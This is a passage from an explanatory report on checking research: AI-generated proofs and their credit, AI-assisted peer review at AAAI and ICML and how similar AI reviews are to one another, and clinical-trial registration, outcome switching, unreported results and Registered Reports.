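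Credit is even harder to check, because it depends on history that the proof may not contain. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind its Yang–Mills construction. OpenAI's solution in September of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, had raised similar questions. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone, but pointed out that the strategy closely followed one suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. The society also objected that outside mathematicians could not use the model that produced the result.

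Earlier in the year, 16 mathematicians had tried to set rules for this in the Leiden Declaration, described in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. They asked researchers to disclose their use of AI, credit earlier work and publish in peer-reviewed outlets, and warned against announcing results before other mathematicians could evaluate them.

The Yang–Mills committee tried to follow a similar principle by holding back OpenAI's material while it checked the proof and the attribution, and drew much criticism. It still thinks a short, fixed delay is valuable because it lets a proof appear with an account of what it establishes. But it decided that the group applying such a policy should not also set it. On 25 November it released everything it still held, marked as unassessed, along with the problems it already knew about.

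## AI reviews at machine-learning conferences

The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's largest meetings, received about 15,000 papers for 2025 and more than 30,000 for 2026. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers recruited over 28,000 reviewers and senior committee members for 2026, nearly three times as many as the year before. The committee grew faster than submissions, so the shortage was mainly of experienced reviewers. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has a similar problem. Its submissions rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and it requires qualified authors to serve as reviewers. Kim, Deng and colleagues surveyed the ICML 2026 committee for *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), and 36% of respondents did not yet have a PhD.

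Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, suspects that AI is behind part of the growth in submissions. If the extra papers are weaker than average, the accepted ones will be less reliable, as in the earlier filter example, even if reviewers keep up their standards. Those standards may also slip. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, which argues for using AI in journal reviewing, points out that a journal near capacity must accept longer delays or relax its standards. Delays also grow faster than the workload. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, a paper takes five times as long to come back as the reviewing itself takes when reviewers are busy 80% of the time, and twenty times as long when they are busy 95% of the time.

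### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI's organisers gave one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for the 2026 conference. Each AI review was clearly labelled and appeared beside at least two human reviews. The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer.

A large language model produced each review in stages. It first examined five aspects of the paper separately: its story (how it sets up the problem), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run code to check the experiments and mathematics, and search the literature to assess significance. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. Another automated check looked for problems such as a review that revealed the authors' identities, and a person inspected the serious warnings. All the reviews took less than a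 day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

The organisers invited authors and committee members to rate both AI and human reviews, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents said how far they agreed with nine statements about a review, on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six of the nine. These are the largest differences in their favour, and all three against them:

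| Quality of the review | Advantage of AI reviews, in points |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raises points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggests better presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggests better research design | +0.49 |
| Is thorough | +0.48 |
| Avoids wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoids technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Avoids overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

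In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly.

The ratings are probably somewhat biased towards the AI reviews. Respondents chose whether to take part, and they knew which reviews came from AI. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. An author may well resent a human reviewer who gave the paper a low score, and the AI reviews gave no scores. Committee members also preferred the AI reviews, but by a smaller margin than authors did.

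Only 13.8% of responding committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. Yet 46.6% thought it had found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch. Perhaps many of those concerns were minor, or the members had already made up their minds. The pilot could not measure whether the AI reviews changed any decisions, because every paper received one, leaving no comparison group.

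Biswas and colleagues also tested the system by having an AI insert 783 errors, one at a time, into copies of papers from the previous AAAI conference. The system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for the same kind of model working from a single instruction. It did best on correctness (76%) and worst on significance (45%), which fits the complaints in the survey. No human reviewers looked for these errors, so the results can't be compared with the *BMJ* study, in which reviewers caught only a quarter of the weaknesses in their test paper. The AAAI test also counts only the errors caught, so a system could score well by listing many doubtful complaints.

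### Two rules for reviewers at ICML 2026

ICML had banned reviewers from using language models in 2025. For 2026 it kept the ban for some reviewers and let others use AI to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on the ban, and did so for 29% of papers. From the other 16,877 papers, the organisers picked 10% at random and put them under the ban too. Kim, Deng and colleagues compared these with the rest:

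| | AI banned (1,686 papers) | Limited AI use allowed (15,191 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The first two differences could easily be due to chance. Reviews were about 7% longer when the conference allowed AI, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher. Adjusting for length removed about half of the difference in ratings.

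Many reviewers broke the rules on language models. In the anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used one, and 36.5% of those allowed limited use admitted at least one forbidden use, such as asking for ideas for criticisms or drafting part of the review. They often blamed their workload or said they had not known where the limit was. The true rates may be higher. An AI-text detector classified only 52% of a sample of reviews of papers under the ban as fully human-written, compared with 37% where the conference allowed AI, although such detectors make mistakes. The conference also hid markers in the papers to catch reviewers who gave them to a language model. It identified 398 reviewers who had broken the ban and rejected 497 papers that these reviewers had submitted.

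Because the organisers assigned the rules at random, the experiment gives a fairly solid answer to one question: allowing limited AI use barely changes average scores or acceptance rates. It says less about the effect of AI itself, because reviewers under both rules used it. How much less depends on how far the rules changed reviewers' behaviour. In a second comparison, the organisers assigned individual reviewers to one rule or the other at random. On 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group, the average scores differed by 0.002 points, with a margin of error of about 0.07 either way. In the survey, 91.5% of the reviewers allowed to use AI said they had done so, 69 percentage points more than under the ban. If the rules made that much difference, using AI probably moves a score by no more than about 0.1 points on average. But the detector found a gap of only 13 points between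 the two randomised groups. In that case, AI could move scores by half a point and the experiment might miss it. (Both estimates assume that permission affects scores only by getting more people to use AI.)

AI use could make reviews less independent without changing the average score. For example, one model might lead two reviewers to overlook a flaw in one paper and two others to imagine the same flaw in a different paper. If reviewers' errors had become more alike, they would cancel less, and papers' average scores would tend to spread further apart. The scores show no sign of this, as the spread was 0.72 points where the conference allowed AI and 0.74 where it did not. But scores don't show whether reviewers named the same problems.

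### One review against another

The most favourable evidence for AI reviews comes from outside the conferences. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with unusually good human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment at length on papers before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high. King and Worthington used the model Claude Opus 4.8 to review each of the 124 eligible papers, which had received 134 human reviews in total.

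GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the human and AI reviews in pairs, judging each pair in both orders in case the order affected its choice. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in 132 of the 134 pairs and that its choice changed with the order in the other two. Three former journal editors, who did not know which reviews came from AI, judged ten pairs each and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases. When the reviews' claims were checked against the manuscripts, about 5% of the assessments of AI claims found an error, compared with 16% for human claims.

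An AI judge might favour AI reviews for their prose style. King and Worthington therefore rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and, separately, compared only reviews of similar length. Turner reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage in both tests. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that they also kept it when the judge could read the manuscript.

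The editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could tell whether a review seemed useful but not whether it was right. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that they may not have known the papers' fields, that an AI model had devised the criteria for comparing reviews, and that few of the papers were qualitative. These objections apply less to the error rates, because a claim that contradicts the manuscript is wrong whatever the judge prefers. More importantly, King and Worthington did not measure whether the AI reviews led to better revisions, or whether an editor who relied on them would make better decisions.

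Specialists in the papers' fields gave slightly older models a more mixed verdict. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, judging whether each was correct, significant and supported by evidence. For GPT-5.2, 60% of criticisms met all three criteria, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 36% for the worst. Two other models did about as well as the best human reviewer. But a smaller share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct (86%, against 92% for the best human reviewer), whereas Claude Opus 4.8 made fewer errors than the experts at rapidPeer.

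Newer models and different kinds of paper may each explain part of that contrast. Many of the papers in the *Nature* journals came with long supplements and code, and the AI reviewers often complained that something was missing when the paper contained it. They also misjudged what a field expects. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details that outsiders would need to repeat the analysis. The specialist called this irrelevant, because the researchers keep such details inside CERN, the European physics laboratory, and nobody expects them to publish everything. An outsider might agree with the AI. In other cases the AI reviewers read the authors' code and found real problems. One specialist was impressed, and admitted to not reading code regularly because it takes too long.

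### How much do reviews of the same paper overlap?

Kim, Yoon and colleagues also compared reviews of the same paper. They paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in the other, then used an AI model to count the pairs that made the same point about the same part of the paper. The share of matching pairs was 21.0% for two AI reviewers and 3.1% for two human reviewers.

Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, measured overlap in real conference reviews, but with a different formula:

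overlap = problems that both reviews raise / problems in the review that raises fewer

If two reviews raise eight problems each and share two of them, their overlap by this formula is 2/8, or 25%. The other method divides the two matches by all 64 possible pairs, which gives 3.1%. The overlap figures in the two studies are therefore not comparable. The studies also covered different fields and used different models to decide which problems matched.

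Counting pairs makes short reviews look more alike. If two reviews raise four problems each and share one, Gusev's formula still gives 25%, but the share of matching pairs doubles to 6.3%. This affects the comparison by Kim, Yoon and colleagues because they limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms. The AI reviews contained 4.2 on average and the human ones 8.8. Multiplying each rate by the average number of criticisms per review gives the average number of matches a criticism has in the other review, which is about 0.9 for AI reviewers and 0.3 for human ones. On this measure, AI reviewers overlap about three times as much as human reviewers, rather than seven times. The limit may also explain part of that gap, since two people who could name only five problems each would probably pick many of the same ones.

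Gusev's figures come from ICLR, the machine-learning conference that Huang used for the simulation described earlier. The conference's reviews for 2026 and 2027 became public in November 2025 and November 2026, and Gusev used versions from the same stage of reviewing:

| | ICLR 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between two reviews of a paper | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Problems per review | 7.20 | 7.31 |
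| Different problems in three reviews | 19.92 | 18.98 |
| New problems that a third review adds | 6.12 | 5.46 |
| Reviews that a detector flags as AI-written or AI-edited | 44.6% | 62.7% |

Each review raised slightly more problems than the year before, but authors who received three reviews learned of about one fewer distinct problem in total. A third review was still well worth having, since about three-quarters of its criticisms were new. An AI model extracted and matched the problems, and three other models that repeated the work on a sample also found a rise.

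AI use may make reviews overlap more. Two reviews of the same ICLR paper overlapped 4.5 percentage points more when both were flagged as AI-written than when neither was. Similar wording does not explain this difference, because when Gusev had a model rewrite old human reviews in its own style, their overlap rose by less than one percentage point.

However, overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have used AI undetected. The 2027 review form's request for "critical" strengths and weaknesses may also have steered reviewers towards the same main problems. The sample more than doubled, from 19,461 to 40,559 papers, so the papers and reviewers may have been different in kind. Reviewers who use AI may also be less experienced, and might have raised the same obvious points without it. A flag doesn't show whether AI found the problems or only tidied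 the prose, since the detector also flags about 40% of human reviews that a model has merely polished.

ICML's organisers could test the cause more directly because they assigned their rules at random. They would need to check whether reviewers allowed to use AI raised more of the same problems than reviewers banned from using it. Outsiders can't do this because the public records don't show which rule applied to each review.

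### When three better reviewers are no better

Even if each AI review is more accurate than a human review, the average of several AI reviews may be no more accurate than the average of several human ones if the AI reviewers' errors are correlated. Suppose each human reviewer's score differs from a paper's true quality by an error with variance 3, and different reviewers' errors are uncorrelated. The average of three scores then has an error variance of 3/3 = 1. Suppose each AI reviewer's score has an error variance of only 1.5, but the errors of any two AI reviewers have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula given earlier for correlated judges, the average of three AI scores has an error variance of 1.5 × (0.5 + 0.5/3), which is also 1.

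If AI errors are unrelated to human ones, other panels compare as follows:

| Panel | Error variance of the average score |
|---|---|
| Three people | 1.00 |
| Three AI reviewers | 1.00 |
| Two people and one AI reviewer | 0.83 |
| Three people and one AI reviewer | 0.66 |
| Six people | 0.50 |
| Six AI reviewers | 0.88 |

The first AI reviewer helps a lot, because it is accurate and makes different mistakes from human reviewers. Further AI reviewers add little, and no number of them could bring the variance below 0.75.

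The same thing can happen when reviewers look for a fatal flaw. In the earlier example based on the migraine paper, three people reviewing independently all miss the flaw 29% of the time. Three AI reviewers that each detect 60% of such flaws, but always the same ones, will together miss 40%. Adding one of them to the three people reduces the chance that all the reviewers miss the flaw to about 11%.

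These numbers are invented, and human reviewers with similar training share errors too. But a correlation of 0.5 between AI reviewers' errors may be plausible. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), Baumann, Pei and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores for ICLR papers correlated at 0.49 with one another but at only 0.15 with human scores. Some of the agreement between AI reviewers must reflect the papers' real quality, so the correlation between their errors could be lower than 0.49. But if they agreed only because they saw the same quality as human reviewers, their scores should correlate with human scores at about 0.47, judging by how closely single human reviewers agreed at NeurIPS in 2014. The much lower figure of 0.15 suggests that AI reviewers also share something else, which could be a common error or a merit that people overlook.

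### Replace, add or restrict

The case for replacing human reviewers rests on cost, speed and the quality of individual reviews. King and Worthington suggest that a journal could publish official instructions for an AI review. Authors would run the review themselves, revise the paper, and submit the final AI review with a letter about any points they dispute. In Turner's summary of the proposals, the editor would also see a second AI review, based on private instructions, and would call in human reviewers for hard cases. Turner thinks AI can now do the part of reviewing that helps authors improve a paper, but that an accountable person should still decide what a journal publishes. This division fits the evidence reasonably well, since King and Worthington tested feedback to authors but not publication decisions.

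*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how fully replacing human reviewers with AI could go wrong. In the model, an AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with what it has learned, but only some of those that disagree. Suppose the AI is wrong about a question that 100 teams study, and 80 of them get it right. If the referee accepts the 20 mistaken papers and a fifth of the 80 correct ones, 20 wrong papers and 16 right ones are published. A reader who trusts the majority of published papers will repeat the AI's mistake, even though most teams were right. The result assumes that the referee is no more likely to accept a correct dissenting paper than an incorrect one. A referee that could recognise good evidence against its own view would do less harm, and nobody should replace human reviewers with an AI without testing whether it can do this.

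Better design may make AI reviews more varied. In *ScholarPeer* (2026), a system of several AI agents scored 0.31 on a measure of diversity across repeated reviews of a paper. Human committees scored 0.43, and models trained specifically to write reviews scored about 0.01 to 0.02. But AI reviews could also become more alike as models are trained on AI-written reviews. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), a model's reviews of the same paper were about 11% less varied when all the reviews in its training data came from AI instead of people.

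Adding one AI review to the human ones, as AAAI did, avoids most of these risks. In the study of *Nature* papers, an AI and a human reviewer overlapped only slightly more than two human reviewers did (5.1% of pairs against 3.4%). Of the AI's criticisms, 26% appeared in no human review, and 82% of those were correct. Someone still has to identify the 18% that were incorrect, and AAAI's respondents already complained about the length of the AI reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) recommends that reviewers form their own assessment before they read the AI's. This would protect their independence but would not save them much time.

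People who want to restrict AI in peer review have several reasons. Baumann and colleagues found that authors can raise AI reviewers' scores without improving the science, and they argue that current systems should not write reviews until researchers have tested them much more rigorously. Some ICML reviewers objected because they thought authors deserved to have another researcher read their work and form an opinion of it. Others worried about confidentiality or about losing their own judgment.

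Bans on AI use are hard to enforce. When more than a fifth of reviewers admit to breaking a ban, the ban mostly deprives honest reviewers of AI help. Some ICML respondents concluded instead that only a complete ban is defensible, because any permitted use will expand. Kim, Deng and colleagues also asked whether ICML should try labelled AI reviews like AAAI's. About 54% supported some version and 30% opposed the idea.

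When an AI review is labelled, the area chair knows where it came from, an advantage that neither a ban nor a permissive rule offers. If two reviewers privately ask the same model about a paper and both report the flaw it suggests, they appear to the area chair to have found it independently.

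## Registering trials and studies before the results are known

Reviewers judge a finished paper and can rarely tell what its authors originally planned. Suppose researchers test a drug that is meant to prevent heart attacks. Patients who take it have as many heart attacks as those who don't, but spend fewer days in hospital. The researchers can claim that the trial was designed to measure days in hospital. They can also keep heart attacks as the main outcome and exclude different groups of patients until an analysis shows a benefit. Or they can publish nothing, so that doctors hear only about trials in which similar drugs did well.

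If researchers have filed their plan in a public registry, readers can see whether the outcome or analysis has changed. They can also see that the trial exists, and ask for its results if none appear.

### From a journal rule to a law

The United States Congress created the registry ClinicalTrials.gov in 1997 for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of several leading journals, later gave researchers a stronger reason to register trials. It announced that from July 2005 its members would consider a new trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient.

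The editors' rule doesn't bind researchers who don't want to publish. Congress went further in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026) explains that this law and its regulations require sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for trials, to submit results as well, usually within a year of the trial's end. According to the Bennett Institute's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, an Oxford website that tracks compliance, the law effectively came into force only for trials due to report after January 2018.

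### Large heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), an American government agency. Researchers had registered all 25 of the trials published in 2000 or later before their results came out, but none of the 30 published earlier.

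| Result on the main outcome | Published before 2000, not registered | Published from 2000, registered |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Significant harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

Chance would very rarely produce such a large drop. The best evidence that registration contributed to it comes from the trials' other outcomes. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If their researchers had been free to present that measure as the main outcome, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, about the same as the old rate. Earlier researchers had more of this freedom, and seven of the 30 older articles did not specify a main outcome.

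However, no early trial was registered in advance and every later one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The share of trials using a placebo hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after), so the drop does not seem to come from testing more drugs against effective treatments, which is a harder test. Companies contributed funds or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which would be expected to favour positive results. Unpublished failures could not explain the drop either, since hiding failures makes the success rate look higher.

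Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. The NHLBI was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. An agency may prefer to test treatments whose value is in doubt, rather than the ideas researchers may favour because they expect them to succeed. Ordinary care for heart patients has also improved. Several of the early successes have held up well. Beta-blockers after a heart attack and drugs for high blood pressure in older people, for example, became standard care. Later treatments had less room to help because patients were already receiving such treatments.

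Kaplan and Irvin doubt that researchers had run out of good drugs, because American regulators had already approved all the treatments tested. But approval shows that a drug has some useful effect, not that it prevents deaths when added to a patient's other medicines.

The type of outcome also changed, but this doesn't explain the drop. By a count from the published list of trials, 16 of the 30 early trials and four of the 25 later ones used a main outcome that stands in for illness, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery. Such outcomes are often easier to improve than survival. Among the trials that counted events such as deaths, strokes and heart attacks, the number showing a benefit still fell from seven of 14 to one of 21.

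Deaths from all causes are another check, since researchers can't easily redefine death. Of the 24 early trials that reported total deaths, five found a significant reduction, and no later trial clearly did. The numbers are too small to be sure that such findings really became rarer, but if they did, something besides registration probably contributed.

Many of the "registered" trials were also registered late. Twelve of the 25 had received funding before 1997, so their researchers could not have registered them on ClinicalTrials.gov before starting. They could still have committed to a main outcome before seeing the results. Registration probably accounts for part of the fall from 57% to 8%, but nobody can say how much, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim to have shown that it caused the fall.

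### When nobody compares the plan with the paper

A registered plan does little good if the published article reports a different outcome and no reader notices. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with the protocol written before the trial began or, if they could not find one, with the registry entry. When an outcome had been dropped, added or changed in status without explanation, they sent the journal a letter for publication.

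They used CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that all five journals were listed as endorsing. It allows researchers to change an outcome after a trial starts as long as they declare the change and give a reason. The team counted declared changes as correct, and found problems in 58 of the 67 trials (87%):

| Journal | Trials | Trials with discrepancies | Letters published | Main outcomes correctly reported |
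|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 | 44% |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 | 25% |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 | 82% |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 | 71% |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 | 96% |

One missing minor outcome was enough for a trial to require a letter and count towards the 87%, and a typical trial had planned about 12 secondary outcomes. The figure therefore does not show that nearly all the trials reached false conclusions. In 13 trials (19%), researchers left at least one main outcome out of the article altogether. Across all the trials, they reported only 55% of the planned secondary outcomes and added 365 new ones without saying so, more than five per trial. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether any particular change had misled readers. They cite an earlier review in which eight studies had examined whether switching outcomes favoured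 significant results, and it did in about half the trials.

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish them and left the trials' authors to reply. The *BMJ* and *Annals* posted their letters online. The *BMJ* formally corrected one article, while *Annals*' editors publicly criticised the project and wrote that pre-specification was "not an altar at which to worship". *JAMA*'s editors considered errors in a registry entry mainly a problem for the people who run the registry.

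The *New England Journal of Medicine* told the team that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". Its editors said they lacked the space to report every outcome, although its articles added an average of three undeclared new ones per trial. They also said that interested readers could compare the article with the protocol themselves. This was easier than at the other journals, since the team could find a protocol from before the trial for 19 of its 22 articles, and its record on main outcomes was the best of the five. But the comparison took the team between one and seven hours per trial. Few readers will spend that long, and those who do will each repeat a check that an editor could do once.

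These checks can go wrong too. Goldacre and colleagues know of two errors among the 756 discrepancies they recorded. The *New England Journal of Medicine* sent reporters a list of supposed errors in the team's assessment of one trial, but its editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. The trial's plan gave an exact time for the measurement, so outsiders could settle the dispute.

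### Trials that never report

In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the reporting law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. It had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials.

Missing results mislead doctors more when they differ from the reported ones. Suppose 40 of 100 trials succeed. If 30 trials go unreported regardless of their results, the success rate among the other 70 will still be about 40%. If all 30 are failures, it rises to 57%. The FDA believes that sponsors often hold back negative results, but its 29.6% figure doesn't measure how often they do, because outsiders haven't seen the missing results.

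Sponsors have had little reason to fear punishment. The FDA can fine them up to $10,000 a day if they fail to correct a violation within 30 days of a formal notice. By July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight notices since 2021 and no fines. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports two more notices in October. That makes ten notices in more than five years, about one for every 300 trials covered by the March 2026 reminders alone.

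Publicly funded researchers can have a worse record of reporting trial results than companies, which Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused of suppressing unfavourable results. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that registries held results within three years for 69% of private-sector trials that ended in France in 2021, compared with 21% of public-sector trials. Neglect may explain much of that gap, since a hospital has no share price to protect. Paris's public hospital group has since promised that by 2028 it will post the results of all the trials it funded.

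Sponsors do better when the regulator asks for a particular study. The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company studies it further. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) describes research that found companies had completed these further studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs concerned and published the great majority of the results.

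### Accepting a study before its results exist

A Registered Report makes comparing the plan with the paper part of peer review. The neuroscience journal *Cortex* launched the modern format in 2013, and *Practical routes to preregistration* reports that more than 300 journals now offer it. At Stage 1, the authors submit their introduction, methods and planned analyses before they collect any data. Reviewers judge whether the question is worth asking and whether the study could answer it. They can ask for a larger sample or a better control group while the authors can still change the design, whereas reviewers of a finished study can only point out such flaws.

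If the plan is good enough, the editor grants "in-principle acceptance", a promise to publish the article whatever the results. The authors then run the study and submit the complete article at Stage 2. Reviewers check whether the study followed the plan and whether the conclusions fit the data. The authors can make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval. They may add analyses they thought of later if they label them exploratory.

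The format removes authors' incentive to distort a study to get it published, since publication no longer depends on whether the result is positive or negative. Two sets of reviewers may well still disagree about a Stage 1 plan, as they do about grant proposals, but they can't favour a plan for its exciting results because they judge it before the results are known.

### Does the format reduce false positives, or attract different questions?

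Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) examined the first hypothesis tested in each of 71 Registered Reports in psychology and 152 ordinary articles. The data supported it in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* cites these figures as evidence that Registered Reports eliminate publication bias.

The gap in positive results between Registered Reports and standard papers may partly reflect authors choosing the format for different questions. A researcher who doubts a famous finding has good reason to want a journal to promise publication in advance, and 41 of the 71 Registered Reports were replications of earlier work. But replications explain little of the gap, because the data supported the first hypothesis in only half of the 30 Registered Reports that were not replications.

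Those 30 may still have tested riskier ideas than the ordinary articles did. A little arithmetic limits how much this could matter. If studies detect 90% of true effects and produce false positives for 5% of false hypotheses, then

share of positive results = 0.90 × share of true hypotheses + 0.05 × share of false hypotheses

The 44% success rate in Registered Reports would mean that about 46% of their hypotheses were true. No share of true hypotheses could produce the 96% success rate in ordinary articles, because only 90% of studies would succeed even if every hypothesis were true. Some failures must have gone unpublished, or researchers must have turned some into successes.

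Suppose that 70% of the hypotheses in ordinary articles were true. Honest and complete reporting would then produce positive results in about 65% of those articles. Of the 52-point gap between the two formats, about 20 points would come from differences in the questions studied and 31 from selective publication and flexible analysis. The 70% is a guess and may be too high, since only about half of the psychology papers retested in the SCORE programme replicated. If fewer of the hypotheses were true, selective publication and flexible analysis would account for more of the gap.

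O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 Registered Reports with two similar standard articles and found that the data supported fewer hypotheses in the Registered Reports. Matching by topic makes the comparison fairer, but two studies of the same topic can start with very different chances of supporting their hypotheses.

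Parapsychology can again serve as a control group, because if psychic powers do not exist, no hypothesis about them is more promising than another. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, compared registered and unregistered studies that the *European Journal of Parapsychology* published over 17 years, after it introduced its early version of the format. They found what they call circumstantial evidence that registration reduced questionable research practices. Researchers who registered their studies may have differed in skill or care from those who did not, so even this comparison can't isolate the effect of the format.

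*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* summarises a 2021 study by Courtney Soderberg and colleagues, in which 353 researchers reviewed 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. The reviewers rated the Registered Reports much higher for the rigour of their methods and analysis, and saw no difference in novelty or creativity. The ordinary papers did not score higher on any of the 19 criteria.

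These ratings measure how good the research looked to other researchers, not whether its findings were true. Studies were also not assigned to a format at random, so any conclusion about cause depends on how well the team chose the comparison papers, as Tim Errington, one of the study's lead authors, says in the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor*. Careful researchers may be more willing to have their plans reviewed.

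### How much does the plan have to specify?

Many researchers preregister a plan without submitting it to a journal, and it may never be reviewed. In psychology, studies preregistered this way tend to have larger samples than similar unregistered ones, but it isn't clear that they report fewer positive results.

*Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Abel Brodeur and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test results from randomised trials in leading economics journals. When researchers adjust their analyses until they reach significance, or journals reject results that fall short, too many published results lie just past the significance threshold. Preregistration alone did not reduce these signs of distortion, but they were weaker when researchers had also filed a detailed analysis plan.

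A vague registration still leaves researchers much of their freedom to choose an outcome after seeing the data. Suppose a team registers "blood pressure after treatment" as its main outcome. It could measure blood pressure at home or in the clinic, use the upper or the lower reading, and take it after three months or six. All eight combinations fit the registration. If the eight results were independent, a useless drug would have a 34% chance of at least one false positive, and even if they were correlated, the risk would be well above 5%. The team could report the best of the eight, and a reader who checked the registry would find no discrepancy. A plan that specified the upper reading, taken at home after six months, would reduce the risk to 5% if the team followed it.

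Brodeur's comparison isn't an experiment either. Economists who write detailed plans may be more scrupulous or have funders who watch them more closely. But the result makes sense, because readers can't tell whether researchers changed a choice that the plan didn't specify.

Researchers also depart from detailed plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes a comparison of registered plans with published papers on event-related potentials, electrical signals from the brain that researchers can process in many ways. On average, the methodological details in the papers matched only 60% of what the researchers had registered. Peter Clayson, who led the comparison, thinks busy researchers don't bother to report small changes that they expect to make no difference, and he does not suspect fraud. They may usually be right about those changes, but readers can't tell a harmless change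 from one that produced the reported result unless the paper discloses both.

### A paper on rigour that misdescribed its own plan

In November 2023 *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper by John Protzko and colleagues, who included prominent advocates of preregistration. Four laboratories had produced 16 new findings in the social and behavioural sciences and then tried to replicate them. They used large samples, preregistration, open methods and a separate confirmatory test of each finding. According to Spiegeloog, a student magazine in Amsterdam, 86% of the replications found a significant effect in the expected direction, and the effects were on average 97% as large as the original ones. The effects retested in SCORE shrank far more. Protzko and colleagues attributed their results to these rigorous practices.

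Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer disputed this. They and other critics thought the project's method of calculation made the replication rate look too high. The project also lacked a comparison group of findings made without the four practices, so the 16 effects may have replicated well because of the practices, or because the laboratories had picked effects that were easy to reproduce.

The article also said that the authors had preregistered their analyses. They had registered the individual studies, but not all the measures and analyses behind the headline claim about replicability. Their original plan focused on the "decline effect", the idea that a finding shrinks as researchers repeat the experiment.

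The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Its editors cited the incorrect statement about preregistration. They also concluded that the authors had misstated what the project was designed to test, chosen outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data, and not reported everything. All the authors agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statement but rejected the editors' other concerns.

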